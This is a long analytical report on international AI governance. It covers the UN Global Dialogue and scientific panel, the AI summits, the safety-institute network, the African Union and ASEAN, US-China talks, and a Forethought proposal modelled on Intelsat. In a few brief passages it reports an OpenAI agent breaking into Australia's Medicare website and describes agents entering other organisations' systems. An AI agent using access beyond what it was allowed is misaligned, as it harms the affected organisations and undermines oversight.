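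That summary isn't binding, because the Assembly gave the Dialogue no power to adopt rules, and the Assembly's own resolutions on a subject like AI are only recommendations to states. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments don't negotiate the summary, which lowers its political weight. A government that dislikes a passage can reply that it never agreed to it, but no government can delay the summary by refusing to agree.

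| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 |
| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the panel |
| About 1 July 2026 | The panel publishes a preliminary report |
| 6 and 7 July 2026 | The first Dialogue meets in Geneva |
| 8 September 2026 | The co-chairs publish their summary |
| 3 and 4 May 2027 | The second Dialogue is due to meet in New York |
| September 2027 | Governments are due to review the Global Digital Compact |

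### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve for three years. IT-Online, which carried the UN's opening statement for the Dialogue, reports that more than 2,600 people applied through an open call. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people to the Assembly. He had to seek expertise and a balance of regions and sexes, and to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs.

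The nationality limit stops American and Chinese researchers from dominating the panel. But with 40 places for 193 states, at least 153 countries have no citizen on it, unless some members are dual nationals. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they are not supposed to take instructions from any government or company. A member from a small country is there to assess evidence, not to argue that country's case. The panel may therefore improve what governments know about AI, but it does not represent their publics.

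The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote. Members voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". America's allies in Europe and Asia nevertheless voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

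Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia who, it said, had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. However, the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without opposing the other 39.

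Governments also tried to influence the panel's work. China wanted it to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. The United Kingdom asked the panel's members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" report a year summarizing existing research. It could report that a type of safeguard often fails, but not tell OpenAI to delay a model. The resolution also gives it no right to test models or see a company's internal records. In its preliminary report, published less than five months after its appointment, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities, according to IISD.

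### Equal seats for unequal countries

The UN argues that the countries most exposed to AI's effects have had the least influence over the rules, and that equal seats in the Dialogue correct this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* explains that many of the governments behind the Dialogue value the UN for its legitimacy, because it is the only platform open to every country.

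Giving each state one seat represents people very unequally. Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country that will co-chair the second Dialogue, has about 47,000 people, while India has more than 1.4 billion. A resident of Saint Kitts and Nevis therefore has about 30,000 times as much representation as a resident of India. The largest such ratio in the US Senate is about 67.

The imbalance matters little in the Dialogue because nobody votes there. It matters more in the Assembly. When the Assembly voted on the panel, the United States, which has legal authority over OpenAI and Anthropic, had one vote, like Tunisia, and no veto of the kind it has in the Security Council. It lost by 117 to 2, but the defeat did it very little harm because the panel is advisory. If the Assembly tried to give every state an equal vote over frontier releases, the United States would have a much stronger reason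 to stay out.

Some countries may also find it harder than others to use their equal seats. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that holding the meetings in Geneva and New York would create financial, travel and visa barriers. The UN has to support both bodies from existing resources, and help with travel for participants from developing countries depends on donations. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote in its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that all countries can take part in the Dialogue but not all are prepared for it. It proposed using the UN budget to fund regional meetings beforehand, so that small delegations could arrive with a position shared with their neighbours.

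Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, so at least 30 UN members sent none. CADE also counts more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, gives higher totals, with over 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, far more countries took part than in the G7 or the other small groups that discuss AI.

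### Government priorities and public priorities

The co-chairs began consulting in January 2026, six months before the session. They held regional, thematic and online meetings, and the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

This might suggest that governments use their seats to ask for technology and investment while their publics worry about danger. Something similar seemed to happen in Germany, where the state governments in the Bundesrat wanted to help local AI companies but asked to be relieved of inspecting AI. The UN's ranking is much weaker evidence, though, partly because of how the questionnaire worked.

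Respondents could select up to four of the seven topics as priorities, so the ranking probably reflects how often each group selected a topic, not which topic each respondent cared about most. CCIA (2026), the American technology trade group, selected both safety and capacity-building, while the Centre for Future Generations selected safety but not capacity-building. As a hypothetical example, if 80 per cent of governments selected capacity-building and 78 per cent selected safety, and the figures were reversed for universities, the two groups would rank different topics first even though their opinions were almost identical.

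Those who wrote to the UN are also a poor sample of the public. The non-government groups included companies, academics, campaigners and technical experts, most of whom work on AI or have a particular interest in it. A trade association for large technology firms doesn't represent the people who use their products. The 2.2 billion people who are offline could hardly have answered an online call for submissions.

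Geography could also explain part of the gap. Most UN members are developing countries, whose governments have reason to want computing power and training. If the other submissions came mainly from richer countries, the gap would reflect differences between rich and poor countries more than differences between governments and their publics. A farmer in a country with unreliable electricity may well agree with her government that access to AI matters more than safety testing a model she can't use.

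The two priorities also overlap. A country needs specialists to test an AI system or repair a hospital network after an attack, so a government may ask for capacity-building to make AI safer. According to CADE, the co-chairs' summary stresses the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI, not just access to it.

A better test would put the same seven topics to a random sample of residents in each country and compare their answers with their government's. The JWS Research survey in Australia found that more people saw AI as a risk than as an opportunity, but that doesn't show whether they would put safety ahead of capacity-building. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the UN's ranking whether governments represent their publics well or badly.

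The speeches in Geneva provide some more evidence. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and no reference to human rights in the statements from Japan and Türkiye. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay did mention human rights. A delegation can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it, and the public can have many interests that no diplomat mentions.

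Uruguay's position is the most interesting, because it had spoken for the Group of 77 at the Assembly in February. A government can evidently support something in its own statement that its bloc's joint statement leaves out. The bloc therefore adds another step between residents and the forum. A voter in Montevideo can influence her government, which can influence the group, but the group then has to find wording that more than 130 countries accept.

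Some groups have no government to speak specifically for them. The Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, which objected to the Wonder Valley project, would have to rely on Canada's delegation or attend as one of more than a thousand organisations. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written by five coalitions of campaign groups, says that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in Geneva and that governments and other participants had few opportunities to engage directly with each other. According to a United Nations transcript of one session, governments and organisations signed up in advance to make remarks.

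### Effects on companies, laws and releases

By early December 2026 the Dialogue had had no visible effect on any developer, national law or model release, partly because of timing. Negotiators had settled the EU's Digital Omnibus two months before the Geneva session, and California and New York had already passed their frontier laws. Australia announced a frontier AI law four months after the session, but a much more obvious cause was that OpenAI's agent had got into the Medicare website. Australian officials may have picked up useful ideas in Geneva, but there is no public sign that the Dialogue changed their plans.

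The session took place a month before OpenAI's first public warning about GPT-6 Astra, and the co-chairs published their summary five days after the rollout began. Even if every government in Geneva had wanted OpenAI to wait, the summary would have come too late, and OpenAI could have ignored it.

The summary's main conclusions would have given little guidance on the release. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

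- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as gaining access;
- gaps in infrastructure, data and skills still determine which countries benefit;
- governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life;
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

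A government could accept all four and still take either side on whether OpenAI should release Astra. The third comes closest to a demand on developers, but it doesn't identify a risk that would justify withholding a model.

The Dialogue also does little to make companies accountable. They may come to Geneva and explain themselves, but they have no duty to attend or answer questions, and face no penalty if governments find their answers unconvincing. Unlike the Australian parliamentary committee that questioned OpenAI, the Dialogue had no specific incident to ask about and no national government behind it that could legislate afterwards.

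The Dialogue's effects could take years to appear and be hard to trace. An official whose government has no AI specialists might use the panel's report to draft a law, or learn from a foreign colleague how to word a public contract, probably without anyone mentioning the Dialogue.

### The dispute over whether talking delays decisions

Critics fear that the meetings will replace decisions. A minister can speak in favour of safe and inclusive AI in Geneva without promising anything. The Centre for Future Generations warned of a forum "where things are said and nothing is recorded", and called a public register of every commitment the most necessary reform. Global Network Initiative reported that participants at an event during the Geneva meetings concluded that the UN had created places to exchange views but had not given affected communities any real power. They also wanted to know how their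 contributions shaped the outcome.

PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) frames the problem around where companies build frontier models, which is mainly in the United States and China. Neither country seems willing to open its laboratories to an international body. The Dialogue can bring together nearly every country that uses the models, but it cannot check the few that produce them.

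The Dialogue's defenders can reply that governments need shared facts, and some practice talking to each other, before they can agree on rules. PassBlue's own comparison with nuclear energy gives this some support. In 1953, American and Soviet rivalry seemed to rule out any international inspection, but the International Atomic Energy Agency was operating four years later because both sides had decided they would rather see what the other was doing.

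Climate policy offers a less encouraging precedent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, two years before governments agreed a climate treaty, but the first binding limits on countries' emissions, under the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005. Governments also approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown. The AI panel needs no such approval, so it can work faster and more independently, but governments can ignore it more easily.

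I think the defenders are right that the Dialogue probably hasn't displaced anything stronger. The United States objected even to an advisory panel, so a body with real powers had little chance of including it in 2025. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how the G7 and other groups also continued to discuss AI separately. But starting with evidence and repeated meetings makes sense only for problems that can wait. It could work for training officials or agreeing on what an incident report should contain. It cannot help with a particular release, because the first two sessions are 300 days apart, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the first 133 of those days.

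The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! think the Dialogue could lead to commitments on access to technology, because many speakers raised the issue and it fits the UN's existing work on development. They expect less on peace and security, since speakers said very little about which forum should stop AI development from becoming a threat to either.

### Plans for the second Dialogue

On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis to lead the second Dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Their task is harder than López and Tammsaar's, because under the resolution they must consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into the September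 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

Governments would have to accept these understandings themselves, which would give the text more weight than a summary by two ambassadors but also make it harder to write. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it difficult to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The resolution sets no voting rule for the understandings. If the co-chairs seek consensus, as UN negotiators usually do, the United States, China or a much smaller country could block wording that would have passed in an Assembly vote.

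Joris de Mooij, a researcher at the same New York University centre, suggests in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the co-chairs use the panel's work to guide the consultations and the structure of the meeting. The resolution already requires the panel to present its annual report at each Dialogue, but governments that first discuss a report when they meet have little time to agree on a response. The panel has begun publishing shorter briefs on particular themes, which governments could discuss before May.

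For example, the panel might find that developers often notice too late that their agents have entered other organisations' systems. The panel could not propose a reporting deadline, because its reports must not be prescriptive, but governments could then try to agree that a developer should tell the affected country within a fixed number of days. Each country would still have to write that into its own law, but Australia, which plans to require rapid incident reports, would have a common standard to copy.

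Others want to change who takes part. The campaign groups asked for regional consultations, help with visas and more notice for speakers. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) argued for including ordinary members of the public as well as organisations. The Centre for Future Generations suggested citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, and formal replies within 30 days to testimony from teachers, doctors and others who deal with AI at work. It also wanted frontier developers to submit data on their models' abilities, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough.

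Technology companies already take part in the Dialogue and have knowledge it needs. But they also decide which models to release, so a bigger role would give more influence to those who already have the most. An assembly chosen by lot would at least include some people who have no influence now.

The Assembly may also decide during the September 2027 review whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms. The resolution sets no end date for either, so they would presumably continue if the Assembly did not decide. The United States could vote against them again and would probably lose again. But it is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, and both bodies depend on existing resources and donations, so they could run short of money even if no one votes to close them.

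## AI summits, safety institutes and regional organisations

Every country can speak in the UN Dialogue, but the Dialogue has no power over any model. Governments also discuss frontier AI in smaller forums, which include the countries where the developers work but leave out most others. Regional organisations such as the African Union include almost every country in their region, so one delegation can speak for dozens of states.

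### What the count of excluded countries measures

Chesterman counts a hundred countries outside all seven main AI initiatives, but the UN advisory body's own 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, gives 118 of the UN's 193 members. Besides the G7 countries, which had joined all seven, that leaves 68 that had joined some. The UN body counted these:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and those of the G20;
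- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI;
- a statement by G7 ministers;
- the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

This choice largely determines both results. Only G7 members can join a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have joined all seven. Without that statement, Australia would also be in the top group, because it took part in the other six.

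The figure of 118 leaves out the UN's own work. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) lists it among the main global efforts. Nearly every country belongs to UNESCO, so counting the recommendation would reduce the figure to almost zero.

The count therefore measures absence from small groups of countries, not from all AI diplomacy. That absence still matters for frontier AI, because the summits dealt with frontier AI more directly than UNESCO did, and 165 UN members did not sign the Bletchley declaration.

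### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no treaty or permanent staff. The host has largely decided whom to invite and what to discuss.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Host's theme | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Safety of frontier AI | A declaration on frontier risks and a scientific report on AI safety |
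| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Safety promises from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US or the UK | "Action", including jobs and culture | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, the UK and China | "Impact", mainly development and access | A voluntary charter on spreading access, and company promises on usage data and testing in more languages |

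The Seoul promises came closest to influencing a deployment decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and 14 other companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. But each company sets its own thresholds. OpenAI also decided for itself whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were enough, and the governments that met in Seoul had no right to overrule it.

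About three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one, and over the same period frontier risk moved down the agenda. Chesterman recalls that many attendees thought the Paris summit resembled a trade show. Four summits are too few to show whether a larger forum is less able to concentrate on dangerous models, because other things changed too. Each summit had different hosts, and President Trump, who was hostile to AI regulation, took office three weeks before Paris.

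India also had good reasons to choose other subjects. Voice&Data's *UN chief calls for science-based global AI governance* (2026) reports that Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras pointed out at a session in New Delhi how little anyone knows about AI's effects on livelihoods in the Global South. A government with hundreds of millions of poor citizens may well consider studying those effects more urgent than setting a threshold for cyberattacks.

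*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the summits into two tracks to keep the focus on advanced AI. The first would deal with cross-border risks and similar subjects, and include leading AI companies and countries that met criteria such as strong AI capabilities or legal authority over developers. The second would let a wider group of countries discuss how AI could serve the public interest.

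Splitting countries into two tracks would probably make the first track more productive, but it sorts them mainly by their ability to act on AI rather than by how AI might affect them. Peru would most likely end up on the second track, even though a hospital in Lima would be exposed to the same cross-border risks that countries on the first track were discussing.

### The network of safety institutes

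Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and in November 2024 these formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

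Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) write in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that Kenya and Singapore are the only members from the Global South. They count eleven members instead of ten, but the claim is correct under their definition of the Global South, which is based on region and ignores income. Singapore is richer per person than the United States, so Kenya is the only member short of money and specialists. China, India and Brazil are not members.

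The network mainly develops methods. Its first guidance document, finished in July 2026, covers how independent evaluators should choose tests, bring out a model's full abilities and keep results comparable. Two institutes that get different results for the same model can then check whether their methods explain the difference. Canada's institute has also argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible, except details that would help attackers. This would benefit countries outside the network, which depend on what its members publish.

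The members have also tested models together. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1, and in 2025 a larger group tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili. The developers had already released all three models, so the results could not affect those releases.

Membership of the network does not give countries access to unreleased models. That depends on separate agreements, such as those between American developers and CAISI, the US testing centre. Kenya can therefore help to write tests without getting access to the next GPT model before its public release. CAISI represents the United States in the network, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), said that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

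Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain instead that the institutes study frontier models while hardly anyone checks the AI systems already in use in poorer countries. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of such systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. In one unpublished audit, a national system that scored 3.9 million Latin American children for welfare risks turned out to be largely detecting poverty. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out audits and would gain from more demand, but rating a model for cyberattacks would indeed not reveal a problem like this to the children's parents.

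Another option is to connect the network with the UN's scientific panel. Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that this would bring a more global view to what the institutes measure and how. It would be easier than admitting 180 more countries, most of which have no institute, but it would not give those countries access to models either.

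### The African Union as a bloc

The African Union (AU) has 55 member states with one vote each, so Seychelles, with about 130,000 people, has the same voting weight as Nigeria, with more than 230 million. A common position usually starts with the ministers responsible for the subject. The members' ambassadors then prepare it for the Executive Council, which normally consists of foreign ministers. The Council seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority, or 37 states. The heads of state can take the final decision.

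The AU's continental AI strategy followed this route up to the Executive Council. Communications ministers endorsed it in June 2024, and the Council did so in July at a meeting in Ghana. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy as a non-binding plan that covers AI's benefits, skills and infrastructure, risks, work with industry, and cooperation within and beyond Africa. The strategy's list of risks includes threats to African values and languages of knowledge, and environmental damage such as electronic waste and data centres' use of scarce water.

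Frontier risks have a small place in African policy. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read 35 speeches and statements by the AU and ten African governments, along with national AI strategies. Development was a prominent theme. The dangers governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and they paid little attention to increasingly capable frontier systems. The sample is small and excludes some material because of language. It also covers governments' public statements, so it cannot show what African residents would ask for.

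African states have more weight in diplomacy when they act as a bloc. They hold 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, or 28 per cent, and the AU has had its own seat in the G20 since 2023. A small country with no AI specialists can also rely on the position its neighbours have worked out.

African states can also bargain with companies together. In 2021 a purchasing body backed by the African Union ordered 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine, a deal that few members could have made alone. Monthly deliveries began only in August, long after rich countries had started vaccinating. A joint order for AI services might win lower prices or a right to inspect the models. But a developer could still serve African buyers last, much as Anthropic chose only American companies and organisations as launch partners for Mythos.

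The African Union (AU) has no formal way to influence frontier developers. Its AI strategy gives no one the power to restrict a model, which the European Commission has. The EU also has its own seat in the international network of AI safety institutes, while Kenya represents only itself there, not the AU. The AU could ask for a seat, but it would have little to contribute without its own evaluators.

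African countries can pass binding laws individually. Okolo and Raji count about 13 with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and four combined AI bills had passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives. But if Nigeria alone set strict conditions, a developer could leave Nigeria more easily than it could leave the whole continent. An AU law could solve this problem only if members agreed to be bound by it and to enforce it.

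The eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) decide by consensus, so any one government can block a common position, whereas 37 African states could adopt one over the objections of the other 18. ASEAN's guide to AI governance, published in 2024, is voluntary and addressed largely to businesses. Reuters reported in 2023 that officials had sent a draft to Meta, IBM and Google for comment. ASEAN was therefore asking large developers for advice on rules they would be free to ignore. Singapore, its only member in the network of institutes, has far more expertise than most of its neighbours and could share it with them.

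### The dialogue between the United States and China

The smallest forum has two members, the United States and China. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

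According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides in the talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents. Such alerts would not help a third country. They would not, for example, have shortened Australia's 84-day wait for news of the Medicare breach.

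After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when the two countries would negotiate them.

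Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump had rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI while in Shenzhen. He was evidently willing to discuss regulation with one rival, though he would not accept it from an organisation of 193 states. The United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's population, but they have legal authority over most frontier developers. A rule on releases agreed by both would have more effect than a unanimous vote of all other countries.

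### Speed and the cooperation of outsiders

The case for small groups is that only a few governments can order a frontier developer to stop, so they need not wait for the rest. Small groups have also moved faster. Companies made their promises at the Seoul summit six months after Bletchley, whereas the Global Dialogue first met almost 22 months after the UN decided to create it. Chesterman, reviewing a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes a similar pattern in arms control, where small groups of like-minded people have sometimes settled norms that later became the basis for wider cooperation.

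But the small groups have been quick mainly at producing statements. The United States did not need to consult any other country to pass a law giving itself a veto over releases, but it had not passed one by December 2026. A group with the right members can act, but its members may still prefer not to, especially if each fears falling behind.

The main objection to selective forums is that the countries left out have less reason to follow their rules or report incidents to them. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, argues in a report that export controls and zero-sum rivalry weaken countries' ability and willingness to take part in AI governance. The report recommends a framework centred on the UN, which is also China's policy, and it doesn't show that any excluded country has hidden an AI incident.

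Public health offers better evidence. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization (WHO), because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a system that links the sharing of viruses to access to vaccines. Indonesia already had a seat and an equal vote in the WHO, but membership had not been enough, because the country wanted something in return for its samples.

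The same may be true of AI incidents. A Kenyan bank that finds an unknown agent in its systems has good reason to report it if doing so brings quick help with repairs, even if Kenya had no part in writing the reporting rules. A small forum could therefore obtain reports from outsiders by offering them help. Getting them to enforce restrictions they had no part in writing would be harder. That matters less while a few American and Chinese companies run the most capable models themselves. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, a restriction works only if the government of every country where people can run copies is willing to enforce it.

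## Proposals for an international AI body with two kinds of vote

The few governments that can order a frontier developer to stop mostly meet in small groups, while the UN Dialogue is open to every country but gives none of them any power. An organisation could try to combine the small groups' power with the Dialogue's broad membership by counting votes twice, once weighted by country and once equally. Forethought, a research organisation, has drafted a plan roughly like this, modelled on Intelsat, which ran the first global network of commercial communications satellites. The second vote could instead go to ordinary people chosen by lot.

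### Forethought's plan

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat shows how the United States and its allies could jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does essentially all economically useful mental work as well as the most capable people. It leaves open who would belong and how members would share votes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives concrete answers, though its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

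The plan has nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential inputs for making advanced chips. Members would fund the project and own it through shares.

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |
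| All countries "in good standing", half of it split equally and half by population | 10% |

One or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would build the models under contract. Members would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The project could deploy a model only after its members had voted to do so, which would reverse the present default.

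Votes follow shares, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model, when to publish its weights, and what principles the developer trains into it. Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so any four could stop a release that the United States wanted. The United States could stop any release by itself, because the others hold only 48 per cent of the votes, short of two-thirds.

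A draft treaty at the end of the same note omits the founders' vote and requires only two-thirds of the shares. That would greatly weaken the allies, because companies can buy shares but can't vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and could release a model over the objections of every other member.

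The plan also includes physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If engineers could make it work, each founding country would also hold one part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of those countries agreed to unlock it.

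### Who the plan leaves out

The nine founders have about 9 per cent of the world's people and would own 67 per cent of the project. Most other countries would get only their share of the 10 per cent reserve, and only if they gave up training frontier models and did not attack members. On current population figures, India would receive about 1 per cent and Peru about 0.05 per cent. These countries would also get cheap, restricted access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that refused the terms would lose all trade in AI and its products.

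Only countries that provide more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the governing board. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. One per cent of that is 10 billion dollars, which is close to a third of what the Kenyan government spends in a year. Several poor countries could pool their money, but the plan has no seat for a group of countries that falls short of the threshold.

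China could buy shares but could not be a founder, because the author assumes the United States would refuse. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is also excluded from the founders to make China more likely to join. The author concedes that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision.

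### How Intelsat divided its votes

Intelsat did more for small members than Forethought's plan would. Its permanent treaty dates from 1971, and the text appears in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981). It set up three decision-making bodies:

- The Assembly of Parties consisted of the member states, with one vote each. It needed two-thirds of those voting for any matter of substance, and normally met every two years.
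- The Meeting of Signatories consisted of the telecoms operators, public or private, that the states had chosen to invest in the system. They also had one vote each, met every year, and set general rules on prices and access.
- The Board of Governors ran the system. Its members' votes depended mainly on how much international traffic their operators sent through the satellites.

The two kinds of vote mostly applied to different subjects. The Assembly could decide on amendments to the treaty, but on general policy it could only make recommendations to the other bodies. The treaty also barred each body from interfering with the others' powers, so a majority of states could not overrule the board on matters such as a contract for new satellites. A state with hardly any traffic therefore had very little influence on the organisation's business, even though its vote on treaty amendments was equal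 to any other state's.

The board had about twenty governors, who represented the largest investors or groups that had pooled their shares. Up to five more governors could represent regional groups. Any five or more operators from one region could claim one of these seats, however small their combined share, but no region could have more than two. Five African telephone companies could therefore have a governor even if they made almost no satellite calls.

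A regional governor's vote still carried little weight, but the board had a second way of deciding in which every governor counted equally. If it could not agree unanimously, it could act in either of two ways:

1. at least four governors voted in favour and held at least two-thirds of the weighted votes; or
2. all the governors except three or fewer voted in favour, whatever their weight.

No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The largest member could block a decision under the first method on its own, since the others had only 60 per cent. But on a board of 25 it would still lose if 22 of the other 24 voted together, so it needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision. Small members could be those allies, which gave a large member some reason to listen to them.

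However, the governors answered to telecoms operators. The American operator, COMSAT, was a private company half owned by telephone and telegraph companies. People in Nairobi were represented on the board only by the operator Kenya had chosen. An AI body that copied this feature would give seats to developers or their largest customers, which is why Forethought's proposal denies companies a vote.

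Members privatised the satellite business in 2001. The treaty organisation continued as ITSO, and ITSO's *Assembly of Parties Rules of Procedure* (2010) shows that it kept the assembly of states.

### How influence shifted after 1964

The members had started with an interim agreement that gave the United States far more control. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the shares of 19 prospective investor countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. The United States had 61 per cent, the United Kingdom 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

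| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible vote | 61% (United States) | 40% |
| Important decisions | The largest member plus others with 12.5% | Either of the board's two methods |
| Seat for small members | Only with 1.5% of shares, alone or pooled | Also through regional groups of any share |
| Bodies with equal votes | None | The Assembly and the Meeting of Signatories |
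| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition |

The interim agreement limited newcomers to a combined share of 17 per cent. Existing members would give this up in proportion to their own shares, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83). The United States could decide ordinary questions alone as long as enough other members attended to form a quorum.

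On 14 listed subjects, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the United States needed partners with another 12.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. But if 60 days passed without a decision on certain urgent matters, 8.5 per cent was enough, which was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. Europe could therefore delay some decisions but could not block them permanently if those three sided with the United States.

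The European countries accepted these terms partly because the agreement obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent terms. Forethought explains that both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power later. The negotiators had aimed for the new treaty to take effect by January 1970, but the interim terms applied until it did so in February 1973.

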